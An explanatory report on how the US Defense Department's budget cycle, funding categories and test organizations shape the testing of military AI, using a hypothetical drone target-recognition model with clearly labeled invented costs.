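# Defense budget cycles and the testing of military AI in the United States

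## How the Pentagon funds and tests an AI system

The United States Department of Defense (DoD) funds the testing of its artificial intelligence (AI) through the same annual process as its ships, aircraft and soldiers' wages. DoD, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, typically starts planning a year's spending more than two years ahead. Congress then grants the money in legal categories, each with its own purpose and time limit. Testing has its own rules and staff. Contractors and program offices test a system while designing it, the armed services test it again with real users, and a small independent office in the Pentagon oversees that later testing for major systems.

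Both arrangements developed around hardware. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that DoD expected 79 of its major programs to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. By contrast, AI developers may replace a model every few months.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) says DoD officials told its auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. For fiscal year (FY) 2027, the Department of War's budget *Overview* (2026) shows a request of $58.5 billion for AI and for joint command and control, the networks that link sensors and weapons across the services. The document lists four parts of that sum, none of them labeled as testing. Test costs are usually included in the budgets of the programs being tested, so the summary doesn't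 show how much of the $58.5 billion would go to testing.

### The four phases of a defense budget

DoD's budget process is called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE). Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara introduced its forerunner in 1961, partly to gain control over budgets that the services had previously written with much more freedom. The Deputy Secretary of Defense now manages the process. *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* (2022), a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes who leads each phase and what it produces.

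During planning, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy reviews the national strategies and the threats they describe, then drafts the Defense Planning Guidance. This document sets priorities for the future force and typically lists areas for more or less investment. A test of one AI model is far too small to appear in it.

Individual systems enter the process during programming, when each military department or defense agency writes a Program Objective Memorandum, a proposal for its forces, people and money over five years. A program manager, the official responsible for developing and delivering a particular system, competes with every other program in the same service for room in that proposal. The Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation then reviews the proposals on behalf of the Secretary of Defense and updates the Future Years Defense Program, DoD's five-year plan. DoD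 must send the plan to Congress each year with the President's budget request.

Budgeting turns the first of those five years into a formal request. The comptroller, DoD's chief financial officer, checks the prices, how the work is spread over time, and whether the service could spend the money within the year. DoD normally sends the request to the White House Office of Management and Budget in December, and by law the President must send a budget to Congress by the first Monday in February.

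Congress acts next, through two pairs of committees. The House and Senate armed services committees write the annual defense authorization act, which sets policy and approves programs but provides no money. Under the Constitution, only an appropriation can release funds from the Treasury (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026), and the House and Senate appropriations committees write the appropriations bills. The armed services committees may therefore endorse a test that the appropriations committees have not funded.

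In execution, the last phase, DoD and the services spend the money, compare results with plans, and shift funds where they must, usually through transfers and "reprogramming", which require them to notify Congress or get its approval beforehand. DoD added "execution" to the process's name only in 2003, partly to stress that it needed to manage this phase better, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on PPBE.

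### Several budgets open at once

The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Each budget cycle lasts more than two years and a new one starts every year, so the cycles overlap. At midyear, DoD is spending one budget, Congress is considering the next, and Pentagon officials are already working on the two after that. The first row below is an example from the Congressional Research Service; the other rows apply the same pattern to the present.

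| Date | DoD is spending | Congress is considering | DoD is programming and budgeting | DoD is planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | FY2022 | FY2023 | FY2024 | FY2025 |
| June 2026 | FY2026 | FY2027 | FY2028 | FY2029 |
| December 2026 | FY2027, under a stopgap | FY2027, full-year bills | FY2028 | FY2029 |
| June 2027, if the schedule holds | FY2027 | FY2028 | FY2029 | FY2030 |

FY2027 began on October 1, 2026, under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds spending at the previous year's level and bars new programs. *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (Hadley, 2026), citing GAO, reports that this was the 38th time in 50 years that DoD had started a fiscal year on a temporary measure. The stopgap runs out on December 11. Congress had not finished the full-year bills by the end of November, and a senator quoted in *December deadline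 to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) expected another stopgap lasting into February or March.

Delays can occur at any point. The FY2026 request was due in February 2025 but came out in stages between May 2 and June 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). The fiscal year then opened with a 42-day shutdown, and most of DoD did not have a full-year appropriation until February 3, 2026, four months after the fiscal year began.

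The budget calendar can delay AI testing even when everyone meets its deadlines. If a team realizes in December 2026 that it needs money for an unforeseen test, the FY2028 request will be almost ready to send, so the first budget the team can enter by the ordinary route is FY2029. That money arrives in October 2028 at the earliest, 22 months later. By then, a model updated every quarter will have changed seven times.

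Critics have complained for years that the Pentagon's budget process, known as PPBE, is too slow. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, objected in 2019 that it needs two years or more of lead time. Congress set up the Commission on PPBE Reform to study the process, and the commission interviewed more than 400 people. Its *Final Report* (2024) lists a lack of agility among the most common complaints and proposes replacing the process altogether. Defenders answer that the schedule is more flexible than it looks, because DoD can amend a request after sending it, ask for a supplement, or reprogram money it already has. These options exist, but each requires a senior official to decide that a test deserves an exception, and a few hundred thousand dollars of retesting is a small request to take to the comptroller.

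### The categories of money

An appropriation lets an agency spend money for a stated purpose within a stated period. Pentagon staff call its category the "color" of the money. Four categories cover most of what DoD spends. The Congressional Research Service tabulated the amounts below, which Congress enacted for FY2026.

| Category | What it pays for | Usual life | FY2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
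| Military personnel | Pay, allowances and moves for people in uniform | One year | 193.3 |
| Operation and maintenance ("operations money") | Running and sustaining the forces, from fuel and training to repairs | One year | 294.4 |
| Procurement | Buying finished equipment, munitions and systems | Three years, longer for ships | 167.5 |
| Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) | Inventing, designing and testing systems | Two years | 145.9 |

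The "life" is the period in which DoD may commit the money to a contract or other obligation; payments can come later. Military construction is another category, with its own appropriations bill.

The research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) account pays for most tests of a system in development. Once a system is fielded, meaning that units have it for real use, operations money generally keeps it running. An update to a fielded AI model is partly maintenance and partly development, because its developers are repairing a working product and also changing how it behaves. Detailed rules determine which account pays for testing such an update.

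Some defense money now comes from outside the annual acts. The 2025 reconciliation law, Public Law 119-21, gave DoD $152.3 billion in what budget officials call mandatory funding, which DoD may commit through FY2029. For FY2027, DoD asked for another $350 billion in mandatory funding. That money would cover $46.0 billion of the $58.5 billion request for AI and command and control, for what DoD calls a sovereign "AI Arsenal" of computing infrastructure. At the start of September 2026, Hadley reported, neither chamber had made meaningful progress on the mandatory funding request.

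### Developmental and operational testing

In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers look for faults while the design can still change. They check the system against its technical specifications, for example by testing whether a drone's camera resolves an object of a given size from a given height, or by counting how many vehicles a recognition model finds in a fixed set of pictures. In operational testing, soldiers, sailors or aircrew use the system in realistic conditions, with bad weather, tired operators and an opponent who hides. Testers then judge whether it is effective for its mission and suitable for the people who have to use it. A model can pass developmental testing but fail operational testing because its alerts arrive too late, or because analysts see so many false alerts that they stop looking at them.

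Weapons also undergo live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does. DoD policy encourages integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers share plans and data so that later tests can be smaller. Traditionally, a factory builds a small first batch of hardware, and operational testers try it before DoD decides on full production. Software has no equivalent production stage, because once a model works on one drone, copying it to a thousand costs almost nothing. The decision to field the model is therefore the last natural stopping point.

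Several organizations share responsibility for testing. Each military department has its own test agencies: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, and separate Air Force centers for developmental and operational testing. These agencies plan the tests and run them with the program offices. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sets policy for developmental testing. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office has the same name, oversees operational and live-fire testing across DoD and by law approves the operational test plans of all major acquisition programs. DOT&E is independent of the programs it assesses. Cuts in 2025 reduced its staff, and GAO found in June 2026 that those who remained had more work than they could handle.

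The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the adoption of AI in DoD. It also writes the policy on AI assurance, meaning the testing, monitoring and documentation that justify confidence in a system for a given use. The services and agencies carry out that policy. The CDAO's chief reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the office was moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The office is responsible for both speeding up AI adoption and ensuring that the systems are trustworthy. DoD says these goals are compatible because people adopt what they trust, but schedules can bring them into conflict.

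DoD's AI-specific test instructions are recent. In December 2024, DOT&E issued *DoDM 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024), a manual that assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The developmental testers followed in February 2025 with the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025). The guidebook has less force than the manual because, according to GAO, test guidance in DoD is generally optional.

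### Why AI needs more than one round

DoD's developmental test office acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components, and that the methods and tools for assessing them are still emerging. Testing is difficult because developers cannot predict from a specification where such a system will fail. An image-recognition model, for example, learns to tell a truck from a rock by training on examples, not by following rules that someone wrote down. By contrast, an engineer who designs a bracket can calculate the load at which it will break and test it near that load.

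Maven, a DoD project that dates from 2017, picks out objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity. A simpler model that looks for trucks from the air might be trained mostly on pictures of deserts in daylight. It may learn to rely on a hard shadow and a dark shape against pale ground. Over a snowy forest, where the shadow is faint and the ground is a patchwork, the same unchanged model would then miss trucks that any person would see, because the pictures are unlike those it learned from.

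Retraining a system to fix one weakness can create another. Suppose the old version finds 90 of 100 trucks in desert pictures and 60 of 100 in snow. The developers add snow scenes to the training data and retrain, and the new version finds 85 in snow and 80 in the desert. The total score rises from 150 to 165 out of 200, so a report that gave only the total would make the update look like an improvement. But a unit that flies over desert would miss twice as many trucks as before. Testers can detect this only if they repeat the desert pictures and score them separately.

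A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that a model misses fewer than one truck in a hundred needs 299 trials in a row without a miss, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If season, terrain and camouflage each matter, the tester needs about 299 trials without a miss for every combination. Strictly, the result also applies only to the version tested.

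Testers do not have to repeat every test for each new version. They can run it against a stored library of pictures in hours, and save flights and aircrews for changes that seem likely to matter. Deciding what to skip is partly a matter of judgment, because nobody can be sure beforehand which changes matter. On a Department of War page about autonomous systems, DoD's test office calls for iterative evaluation as the systems' capabilities grow. Agencies across the federal government, not only the military, have trouble with testing. For a study published in April 2026, they told GAO that their difficulties in buying AI included early testing and continuous evaluation, as well as traditional acquisition timeframes.

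### What might hold a test back

In a hypothetical example, initial testing of a target-recognition model for a surveillance drone costs $8 million, with $5 million for developmental testing and $3 million for operational testing. The model is then updated four times a year, and each update costs $0.5 million to retest.

If testing of an AI system falls behind its fielding, the lag could come from the timing of the budget, its categories, the size of the test offices, or choices unrelated to the calendar. How much each contributes is an open question. People inside the process readily blame the timing, with good reason, because the budget has a two-year lead and stopgap funding is habitual. The categories are also a plausible cause. The Commission on PPBE Reform described how operating funds that expire after one year lead to hurried spending on lower priorities at the year's end. Such funds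 are poorly suited to retesting that continues for as long as a model is in use. A shortage of specialists at a test agency or oversight office could also delay a fully funded test.

Choices are harder to see in a budget, but the evidence for them is at least as strong. GAO has long found that weapons programs start with unrealistic plans that make optimistic assumptions about test results. When the tests find faults, the schedule slips and the program blames testing. Receiving more money earlier would not have helped. Leaders can also choose to test less or to field systems sooner. In November 2025, a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense directed DoD to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements to field weapons faster. The department's January 2026 AI strategy made speed a priority.

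Dates and account names can sometimes be used to tell these causes apart. Suppose the hypothetical drone program had its $2 million a year for retesting available in the right category when an update went out, and nobody ran the test. Then neither the budget calendar nor the funding category explains the gap, and the places to look are staff, test ranges and the manager's decision. If Congress was ready to fund a new test effort but a stopgap spending bill kept it from starting, the calendar does explain the gap. The cause is harder to identify when a program never asked for retesting money, because the budget looks the same whatever the reason. The manager may have decided that a request would take two years and come too late to be worth making, or may have assumed that one round of testing would be enough.

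## Estimating test costs and getting them into the five-year plan

Before a program manager can ask for test money, someone has to work out which tests the system needs and what they will cost. The Department of Defense (DoD) records this in a test strategy, which large hardware programs call a test and evaluation master plan. DoD's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), a manual from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, sets out what the strategy must contain. The costs then pass through the program's overall estimate, the service's five-year proposal, the Pentagon's reviews and the President's budget, and officials can cut them at any step.

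### From test strategy to budget request

The program manager first sets up a team of developmental and operational testers while the program is still drafting its acquisition strategy. For each decision that the tests must inform, the team lists the measures that matter and the data needed to evaluate them. In the hypothetical drone program, the decision to field the model might depend on the share of trucks it finds in snow and the number of false alerts an analyst receives per hour.

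Next, the team describes each test event's purpose, conditions and length and, where appropriate, its sample size and statistical confidence. It lists what the events will use, including aircraft, ranges, targets, operators, mock opponents and software. Under the manual, the team must estimate the cost of these resources by fiscal year and by program element, a numbered budget line for one program or activity. It must also compare the test budget with the funding in the service's program proposal. If the hypothetical drone's tests cost $8 million and the proposal contains $5 million, the strategy should show the gap.

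Some of the manual's instructions are already out of date, including the one to consult documents from the joint requirements process, which set the performance a system must reach. In a 2026 memorandum, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*, the Secretary of War announced that DoD had replaced its "legacy requirements processes". A team writing a strategy in 2027 may have to look elsewhere for its performance targets.

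Cost estimators work from a separate technical description of the program, and the manual requires them to include testing. For the largest programs, the test resources should also match the test budget exhibits, according to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, DoD's school for acquisition staff.

The service then decides how much of the estimate to include in its program proposal. Each proposal describes the risks of leaving programs unfunded or underfunded, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a manager who fails to get a test funded can try to have the lack of testing listed as a risk.

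During the Pentagon's reviews, test money is more vulnerable to delay than, for example, money for salaries. The comptroller checks whether a program can spend its money in the year requested, and a test can't start until developers deliver something to test. If reviewers expect the drone's model to arrive late, they have a sound reason to move the test money to a later year. But if the model then arrives on time, the program won't have the money to test it.

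Program proposals are internal documents, so outsiders usually don't see the request until the President's budget reaches Congress. Even then, an $8 million test may be hard to find within a much larger program element.

The manual does give testers some leverage. For programs on DOT&E's oversight list for operational or live-fire testing, neither kind of test may begin until DOT&E has approved the test strategy, including its projected funding. For other programs, the official who decides whether the program may proceed gives that approval. However, approving a projection doesn't appropriate the money, and a service may still cut it later. The team should then revise the strategy, but doing so doesn't restore the funds. The rule also governs only when a test may start, and other rules determine whether a program may field a system without one.

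### What makes AI tests hard to price

An AI model needs to be tested on data its developers have never seen. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the AI test manual from the Department of Defense's operational testing office (DOT&E), requires an "independent" test dataset that shares no examples with the data used to build the model. The dataset must resemble real operations and include conditions absent from the training data.

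The cost of such a dataset can grow quickly as test conditions are added. Suppose the hypothetical drone must work over four kinds of terrain, in three seasons, against trucks with and without camouflage. That makes 24 combinations, and meeting the earlier standard of 299 trials without a miss in each takes 7,176 pictures. If the users later decide they also need the model to work at night, the total doubles to 14,352. An estimator who budgeted for night flying as a small addition would badly underestimate the cost.

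A video with 299 frames of the same parked truck provides little more evidence than a single picture, so the testers need different trucks, places and days. They also have to wait for winter to photograph trucks in snow. People must then label the pictures by marking where the trucks are, and they need security clearances if the imagery is classified.

Independent data can also lose its value through use. When the model fails on certain pictures, its developers will want to see them to fix the problem. Once the developers have trained on those pictures, the testers can no longer use them as an independent check and must collect replacements. Under the AI manual, the independent dataset is expected to grow over time, so a program that budgets for only one collection has underestimated the work.

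Simulation can replace some flights, especially for rare or dangerous situations. But testers first need data from live tests to show that the simulation represents the real system and its surroundings accurately enough. If planners lower a test budget because simulation will replace some flights, they should also include the cost of the flights needed to validate the simulation.

Adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model, adds another cost. The AI manual lists several kinds of attack, including data poisoning, which corrupts the model's training data, and evasion, which alters its input. In an evasion attack, someone might paint a pattern on a truck so that the model misidentifies it. These tests require people who know how to break models, and a successful attack may lead to a repair that needs its own test.

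Live trials are still necessary because the pictures alone can't show how an analyst will behave during a long shift. The program has to pay for aircraft and range time and find a unit whose members can take part. The AI manual also calls for AI experts on the test team and a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data. The program must provide computing and storage too, since testers may run the model millions of times. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) explains that AI systems often require considerable computing power. Test sets also have to be large enough to give statistically meaningful results.

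The AI manual gives no costs for any of this. The $8 million in the drone example is invented, and we have found no published figures for a comparable DoD model to check it against.

Early estimates will probably miss some of these costs because the test methods are unfinished. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, examined hypersonic weapons, directed energy and AI in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) and concluded that test methods for such technologies need to mature alongside them. A team pricing a test two years ahead may therefore have to guess which tools will exist. The guess is harder for generative AI, which creates text or images, and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. DOT&E excluded both from its 2024 AI manual until test procedures for them matured.

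The list of test methods has also grown. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes continuous testing and runtime assurance, which generally means monitoring a system while it operates and intervening if it leaves safe limits. A cost estimate based on a single test period would leave out much of that work.

Contracts can also lead to unexpected costs. Testers need the developer's training data and technical details to judge whether a test set is independent. DoD's manuals tell programs to secure this access in the contract, and an early version of the test strategy should go out with the request for bids. A manager who forgets to secure access may have to buy it later, when only one company can sell it.

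Some underestimates are self-serving. An article in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) argued that tight budgets and schedules reward overly optimistic projections because such projections help programs win funding. Managers may be tempted to underestimate test costs, since they can lower the estimate simply by assuming that the model will pass the first time.

### The 21-month wait

Suppose the hypothetical drone team discovers in January 2027 that it has no money for its initial testing, which will cost $8 million. The first budget that can normally include the money is FY2029. The table follows the normal schedule and assumes the developers update the model every three months, starting in April 2027.

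| Date | Step toward the FY2029 budget | Model updates so far |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The team identifies the need | 0 |
| February 2027 | DoD issues its planning guidance | 0 |
| July 2027 | The service submits its program proposal and budget estimate | 2 |
| December 2027 | DoD sends its request to the White House budget office | 3 |
| February 2028 | The President's budget goes to Congress | 4 |
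| October 2028 | FY2029 begins and money can arrive | 7 |

The dates match DoD's published descriptions of the process. The February guidance follows the pattern for the FY2024, FY2025 and FY2026 budgets in DoD's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform Implementation Report* (2025). Older Defense Acquisition University training slides list July for the service's submission and February for the President's budget. The wait is therefore 21 months if every deadline is met, and longer if Congress passes the budget late.

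The wait for money depends heavily on when the team discovers the need. If the team discovers it in June 2027 and can still get into the July proposal for FY2029, the money could arrive in 16 months. If it finds out in August, the next regular proposal is for FY2030, and the wait becomes 26 months. The Secretary of Defense can order changes to the FY2029 proposal during the autumn review, but a small program would need a senior official's help to get one. Each service has to settle its priorities before it submits its proposal, so a program's real deadline is earlier than July.

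By October 2028 the team would be testing the eighth version of a model using an estimate written for the first. Some of the estimate should still be accurate. Pictures of trucks in snow remain useful for testing any version, and an hour of flying costs about the same. The adversarial tests are less likely to be reusable, because an attack designed for one version may not work on another. If the developers have added a sensor or a new type of target, the team also needs more data than the estimate covers.

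The estimate should also cover the years after the first test. If initial testing takes up FY2029 and quarterly retesting begins in FY2030, the hypothetical program needs $16 million over the five-year plan, twice what it would request for the initial tests alone.

### Ways to get money sooner

A manager with a broadly written program element may not have to wait. If the budget describes the drone's work as "sensor processing improvements", for example, the manager can probably pay for an unplanned test by delaying some other improvement. But the broad wording also makes it hard for Congress to tell how much the program spends on testing, and it lets the manager take money out of testing without attracting attention.

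Another option is to keep a management reserve, money set aside for problems that nobody has identified yet. This suits AI well, since the team can be fairly sure that some update will need extra testing without knowing which one. But a reserve is hard to defend when reviewers ask how a program will spend each dollar within the year. The manager also controls the reserve, and may spend it on a late software delivery before any tester asks for it.

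Several programs can instead share a budget line, such as a central fund for test tools. A central office can respond faster than the full budget process and can buy one dataset for many users, but each program gives up control over priorities. DoD's Test Resource Management Center pays for some projects too large for one military department, but they must meet the needs of more than one service, as GAO noted in its 2025 audit of weapons testing. A dataset for one Army drone would be unlikely to qualify.

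Rapid-acquisition funds can pay for urgent needs, usually with a senior official's approval and for a limited time. Under the Department of Defense's urgent acquisition rules, programs plan some operational testing before deployment and some afterward, so troops may be using a system before testers have finished. When the urgent money runs out, the program still needs funding in the five-year plan.

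DoD can also ask Congress to let it move money during the year. According to its reform implementation report, it asked to start 61 new programs this way from FY2020 through FY2023, and all four defense committees approved 43 of them (70 percent) in full. This suggests that the route is workable, but the whole department made only about 15 requests a year. The count leaves out managers who never asked, and it doesn't show how long approval took or whether any requests were for testing. A new test within an existing program may not count as a new program, in which case the manager would need less permission.

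### How testing gets squeezed

Even if the budget includes $8 million for tests, the program may spend less on them. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers rely on programs for funding and have no money of their own to invest in tools. The manager responsible for finishing the system on time therefore also controls much of the money for testing it.

A modest overrun in development can greatly reduce the money left for testing. Suppose the hypothetical drone program receives $30 million in FY2029, with $22 million for development and $8 million for testing. If development costs 10 percent more than planned, the manager must find another $2.2 million. By the time the overrun becomes clear, the program may already have spent the $5 million for developmental testing, leaving $3 million for operational testing. Taking the $2.2 million from that would remove almost three-quarters of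 it.

Schedules produce the same effect. If the developers deliver four months late and the fielding date stays fixed, the testers lose four months. DoD's strategy manual calls for enough time between tests to correct faults, and enough afterward to analyze the results. A manager who is running late can mistake those gaps for spare time. Without them, the testers may still complete every planned event, but the developers have no chance to act on the results.

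A service may also take test money to pay for needs outside the program. If it is short of funds for an older aircraft, for example, it may look for money not yet committed to a contract, and test money often stays uncommitted until late because testers are waiting for the system. The article in Defense Acquisition Magazine warned more generally that overruns may divert resources from other important areas and programs.

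It is less clear how often this happens to testing. GAO's 2025 audit was meant to assess DoD's modernization plans and test policies, not to measure lost test money. Congress has sought more direct evidence. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY23 NDAA CITI Subcommittee Mark*, a draft of part of the FY2023 defense authorization act, would have required DOT&E to study whether at least one major program in each of the Air Force, Army, Marine Corps and Navy had sufficient test resources. The final act required a study on that subject, which DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for 2024 lists as complete. DOT&E also lists a July 2024 assessment of whether DoD and the services were funding the facilities, equipment and staff for the tests they had agreed to on programs DOT&E oversees.

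These lists give titles and dates or status, but not findings. No public audit found so far measures how much test money programs lose to overruns, for AI or anything else. The argument that testing absorbs overruns therefore rests on who controls the money and the order of the work. Both are good reasons to expect testing to lose money, but they don't show how much.

### Better planning or a faster cycle

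GAO attributes many delays to unrealistic plans rather than to testing itself, so it recommends involving testers early, while a program is still choosing its strategy and writing its contracts. Under DoD policy, programs are already supposed to form a test team early, but GAO found that the policy doesn't specify when. GAO also reviewed documents from eight weapons programs and found no evidence that they had adopted early tester involvement and its other recommended practices.

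This answer is convincing for the hypothetical drone's first $8 million. Anyone starting a target-recognition program knows that the model will need independent pictures, trial flights and attempts to fool it. A team that discovers this in January 2027 has made a planning mistake, and the 21-month wait is a result of that mistake. Programs can also plan for some retesting. One that intends to update its model four times a year can request funds for four rounds of tests without knowing what the updates will contain.

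Planning helps less when the need is new. An opponent may start using a type of camouflage that no one had seen when the service wrote its proposal, or a much better model may become available halfway through the cycle. One official told the Commission on PPBE Reform that the slow process makes it hard to influence an upgrade to an existing product or to counter new threats. A reserve could cover such cases, but only if reviewers agree to fund tests that the program can't yet describe. A team with good foresight can reduce the number of surprises, but it still needs a way to get money during the year for the rest.

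GAO made 13 recommendations in its 2025 audit, and DoD accepted most of them at least in part. One was to give testers a say in acquisition strategies. According to GAO, as of March 2026 DoD planned to respond by revising its test and systems engineering policies by the end of the year. If testers have that say, a new AI program would be more likely to include its test costs in its first five-year plan. A program already under way would still have to submit its missing costs in the next July proposal.

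## Choosing which kind of money pays for each test

A program can have enough money for a test and still be unable to pay for it because the money is in the wrong category. The program manager must match every test to RDT&E, procurement or operations money. This is fairly easy before a system enters service but harder once troops are using it and its developers keep changing the model.

### The limits in law

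Federal law limits the use of an appropriation by purpose, time and amount. The purpose rule allows an agency to spend an appropriation only on the things for which Congress provided it. The time rule, known as the bona fide needs rule, restricts an appropriation to genuine needs of the period it covers. Under the Antideficiency Act, which limits the amount, officials may not commit more money than they have, or commit it before Congress has provided it.

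The manager of the hypothetical drone program couldn't pay for developmental testing with money that Congress provided for buying finished drones. The manager also couldn't use operations money left over in September 2029 to retest an update due the following spring. But a separate law lets DoD sign contracts of up to 12 months for recurring services, even if they cross into the next fiscal year. Such contracts suit day-to-day monitoring better than a retest that ends with a single report.

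An official who charges a test to the wrong account can often correct the mistake by charging the right one, but only if that account had enough money when the commitment was made and still has enough at the time of the correction. Otherwise the official may have violated the Antideficiency Act. The agency must report a violation to the President and Congress, and it can suspend or dismiss the people responsible. A knowing and willful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison. Few managers would take that risk to test an update a month earlier, so in unclear cases they are likely to wait for a lawyer or comptroller to decide.

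### DoD's rules on testing and software

DoD turns these laws into detailed instructions in its Financial Management Regulation, which has more than 7,000 pages. Users can find it difficult to navigate and understand, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which DoD asked to recommend improvements. The rules on categories of money are in *Financial Management Regulation Volume 2A, Chapter 1* (2008). DoD still listed the October 2008 edition in its online index in August 2026.

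Operations money can buy equipment only if the complete system costs less than a set limit. The chapter's figure of $250,000 is out of date, because Congress raised the limit to $350,000 in the 2023 appropriations act, according to the Department of Defense's *Interim Guidance Regarding Increased Threshold for Determination of Expense and Investment Costs* (2023).

For most tests, the kind of money depends on whether DoD has accepted the system for operational use. RDT&E money pays for the developmental and operational tests that lead to acceptance. Programs generally use procurement or operations money for later tests. The regulation's examples include quality control, routine tests that support logistics, and tests related to operating and maintaining equipment.

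Software complicates this rule because a program may field an early version before it has met all its requirements. The regulation calls the finished product the "objective system", which the requirements documents define. RDT&E money pays for the development and testing needed to complete the objective system, even if troops already use an early version. It also pays for major upgrades. Operations money pays for maintenance releases, meaning those that involve neither "significant performance improvements" nor "extensive testing".

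These software rules cover information technology outside weapon systems and other major equipment. They probably apply to the hypothetical drone's model if the model runs on an analyst's computer. If it runs aboard the drone, separate rules on "product improvement" are more likely to apply. Under those rules, RDT&E money pays for a redesign that extends the system's "performance envelope", roughly the limits of what it can do. For an update within the envelope, the program uses procurement money while DoD is still buying the drones, and operations money after production ends.

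However, if an update within the envelope needs developmental testing, or operational testing by an independent agency, the program pays for the improvement with RDT&E money. The wording leaves some doubt about whether any developmental test counts or only one that an independent agency conducts. The program is supposed to consult DOT&E formally before deciding that an update needs no such testing.

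Funding for the same retraining could therefore come from different accounts depending on which computer runs the model and whether the drones are still in production, though neither fact has much to do with how risky the update is.

### The drone's tests, line by line

The table below applies the rules to the hypothetical drone program. All the amounts are invented.

| Cost | Likely category | Reason | What could change the answer |
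|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing, $5 million | RDT&E | It takes place before DoD accepts the system | DoD buys a finished commercial model |
| Initial operational testing, $3 million | RDT&E | It leads to acceptance for operational use | Units still pay their ordinary expenses from operations money |
| Retesting after retraining that restores performance, $0.5 million | Operations | The update maintains an existing ability | The update needs extensive or independent testing, or the model never met its original requirement |
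| Retesting after retraining that adds a function, $0.5 million | RDT&E | The update extends what the system can do | The new function is a minor improvement made during routine maintenance |
| Monitoring in use | Operations | It is part of running a fielded system | Developers use the work to design the next version |

The choice of funds is clearest for the initial tests, but buying a commercial model would complicate it. DoD can use procurement or operations money for a commercial product that needs no alteration. But if DoD needs an operational test to find out whether the product is effective and suitable for military use, the whole effort belongs in RDT&E. A manager who had planned to buy a commercial recognition model with operations money would then need RDT&E money instead.

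Another exception allows operations money to pay for the staff and support of units that try out a commercial product to work out how to use it or organize around it. Which account pays may therefore depend on whether the people running a trial describe it as testing the product or learning to use it, even though they might fly the same missions.

Retraining that restores performance is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a fielded model found 85 of 100 trucks in snow until an opponent's new paint reduced that to 60. Retraining it to find 85 again looks like maintenance, so operations money would pay for the update and its tests. If the model had never found more than 60 but was required to find 85, the same retraining would complete the objective system, so RDT&E money should pay. If it was required to find only 60, reaching 85 could count as a significant performance improvement, which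 RDT&E money should also pay for.

Testers could use the same pictures and get the same final score in all three situations, so the manager can tell the situations apart only by checking the requirement and the earlier results. Requirements can also change during development, and with them the definition of a finished system. Programs on DoD's software acquisition pathway, a set of procedures meant for frequent software releases, may use a short statement of needs that they update periodically.

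A new function, such as recognizing boats, is usually easier to classify. But a program might reasonably treat a smaller addition, such as telling covered trucks from open ones, as a minor improvement made during maintenance.

Monitoring can combine several kinds of work. An engineer who checks the drone's alerts for signs of failure is helping to operate the system. If the same engineer uses those alerts to design a better model, that work is development. The regulation requires programs to split a broad software effort into separate tasks and budget each by its purpose. This is sensible for a large contract but awkward when one person does both tasks in an afternoon.

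The regulation instructs officials to choose RDT&E if the right category is still in doubt. That gives a cautious manager a legal default, but a program that budgeted only operations money for retesting can't follow it unless it finds RDT&E money elsewhere.

### Why more testing can change the account

These rules can discourage testing, because the amount of testing helps determine the category. Extensive testing is a reason to treat a software release as more than maintenance, but the regulation's software section doesn't define "extensive" in hours, flights or dollars. A $0.5 million retest with new pictures and several flights might well count as extensive. For software aboard the drone, a requirement for an independent operational test moves both the test and the improvement itself into RDT&E.

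Suppose an update to the hypothetical drone costs $1 million to develop and $0.5 million to test, and the program has only operations money. If testers ask for an independent operational test, the manager needs $1.5 million of RDT&E money. If the manager decides that a quick check against stored pictures is enough, the manager can probably pay for everything with operations money. The manager therefore has a reason to choose the smaller test even when the program can afford the larger one.

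Nobody appears to have measured how often managers respond this way. The rules on product improvement require formal consultation with DOT&E, which should make it harder to avoid a necessary test, but the section on other software doesn't include that requirement.

An honest forecasting error can also leave a test unfunded. Suppose the manager expects two of the year's four updates to restore performance and two to add functions, so the program budgets $1 million of operations money and $1 million of RDT&E money for retesting. If three updates add functions, the program needs $1.5 million of RDT&E money and only $0.5 million of operations money. The total is still right, but the program doesn't have enough RDT&E money to pay for one of the tests.

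Officials may be able to move money between the accounts, possibly after asking Congress. The manager could instead delay one update or argue that it counts as maintenance. The unused operations money expires at the end of September, and another office may claim it sooner if operations accounts are short, as they were in 2026.

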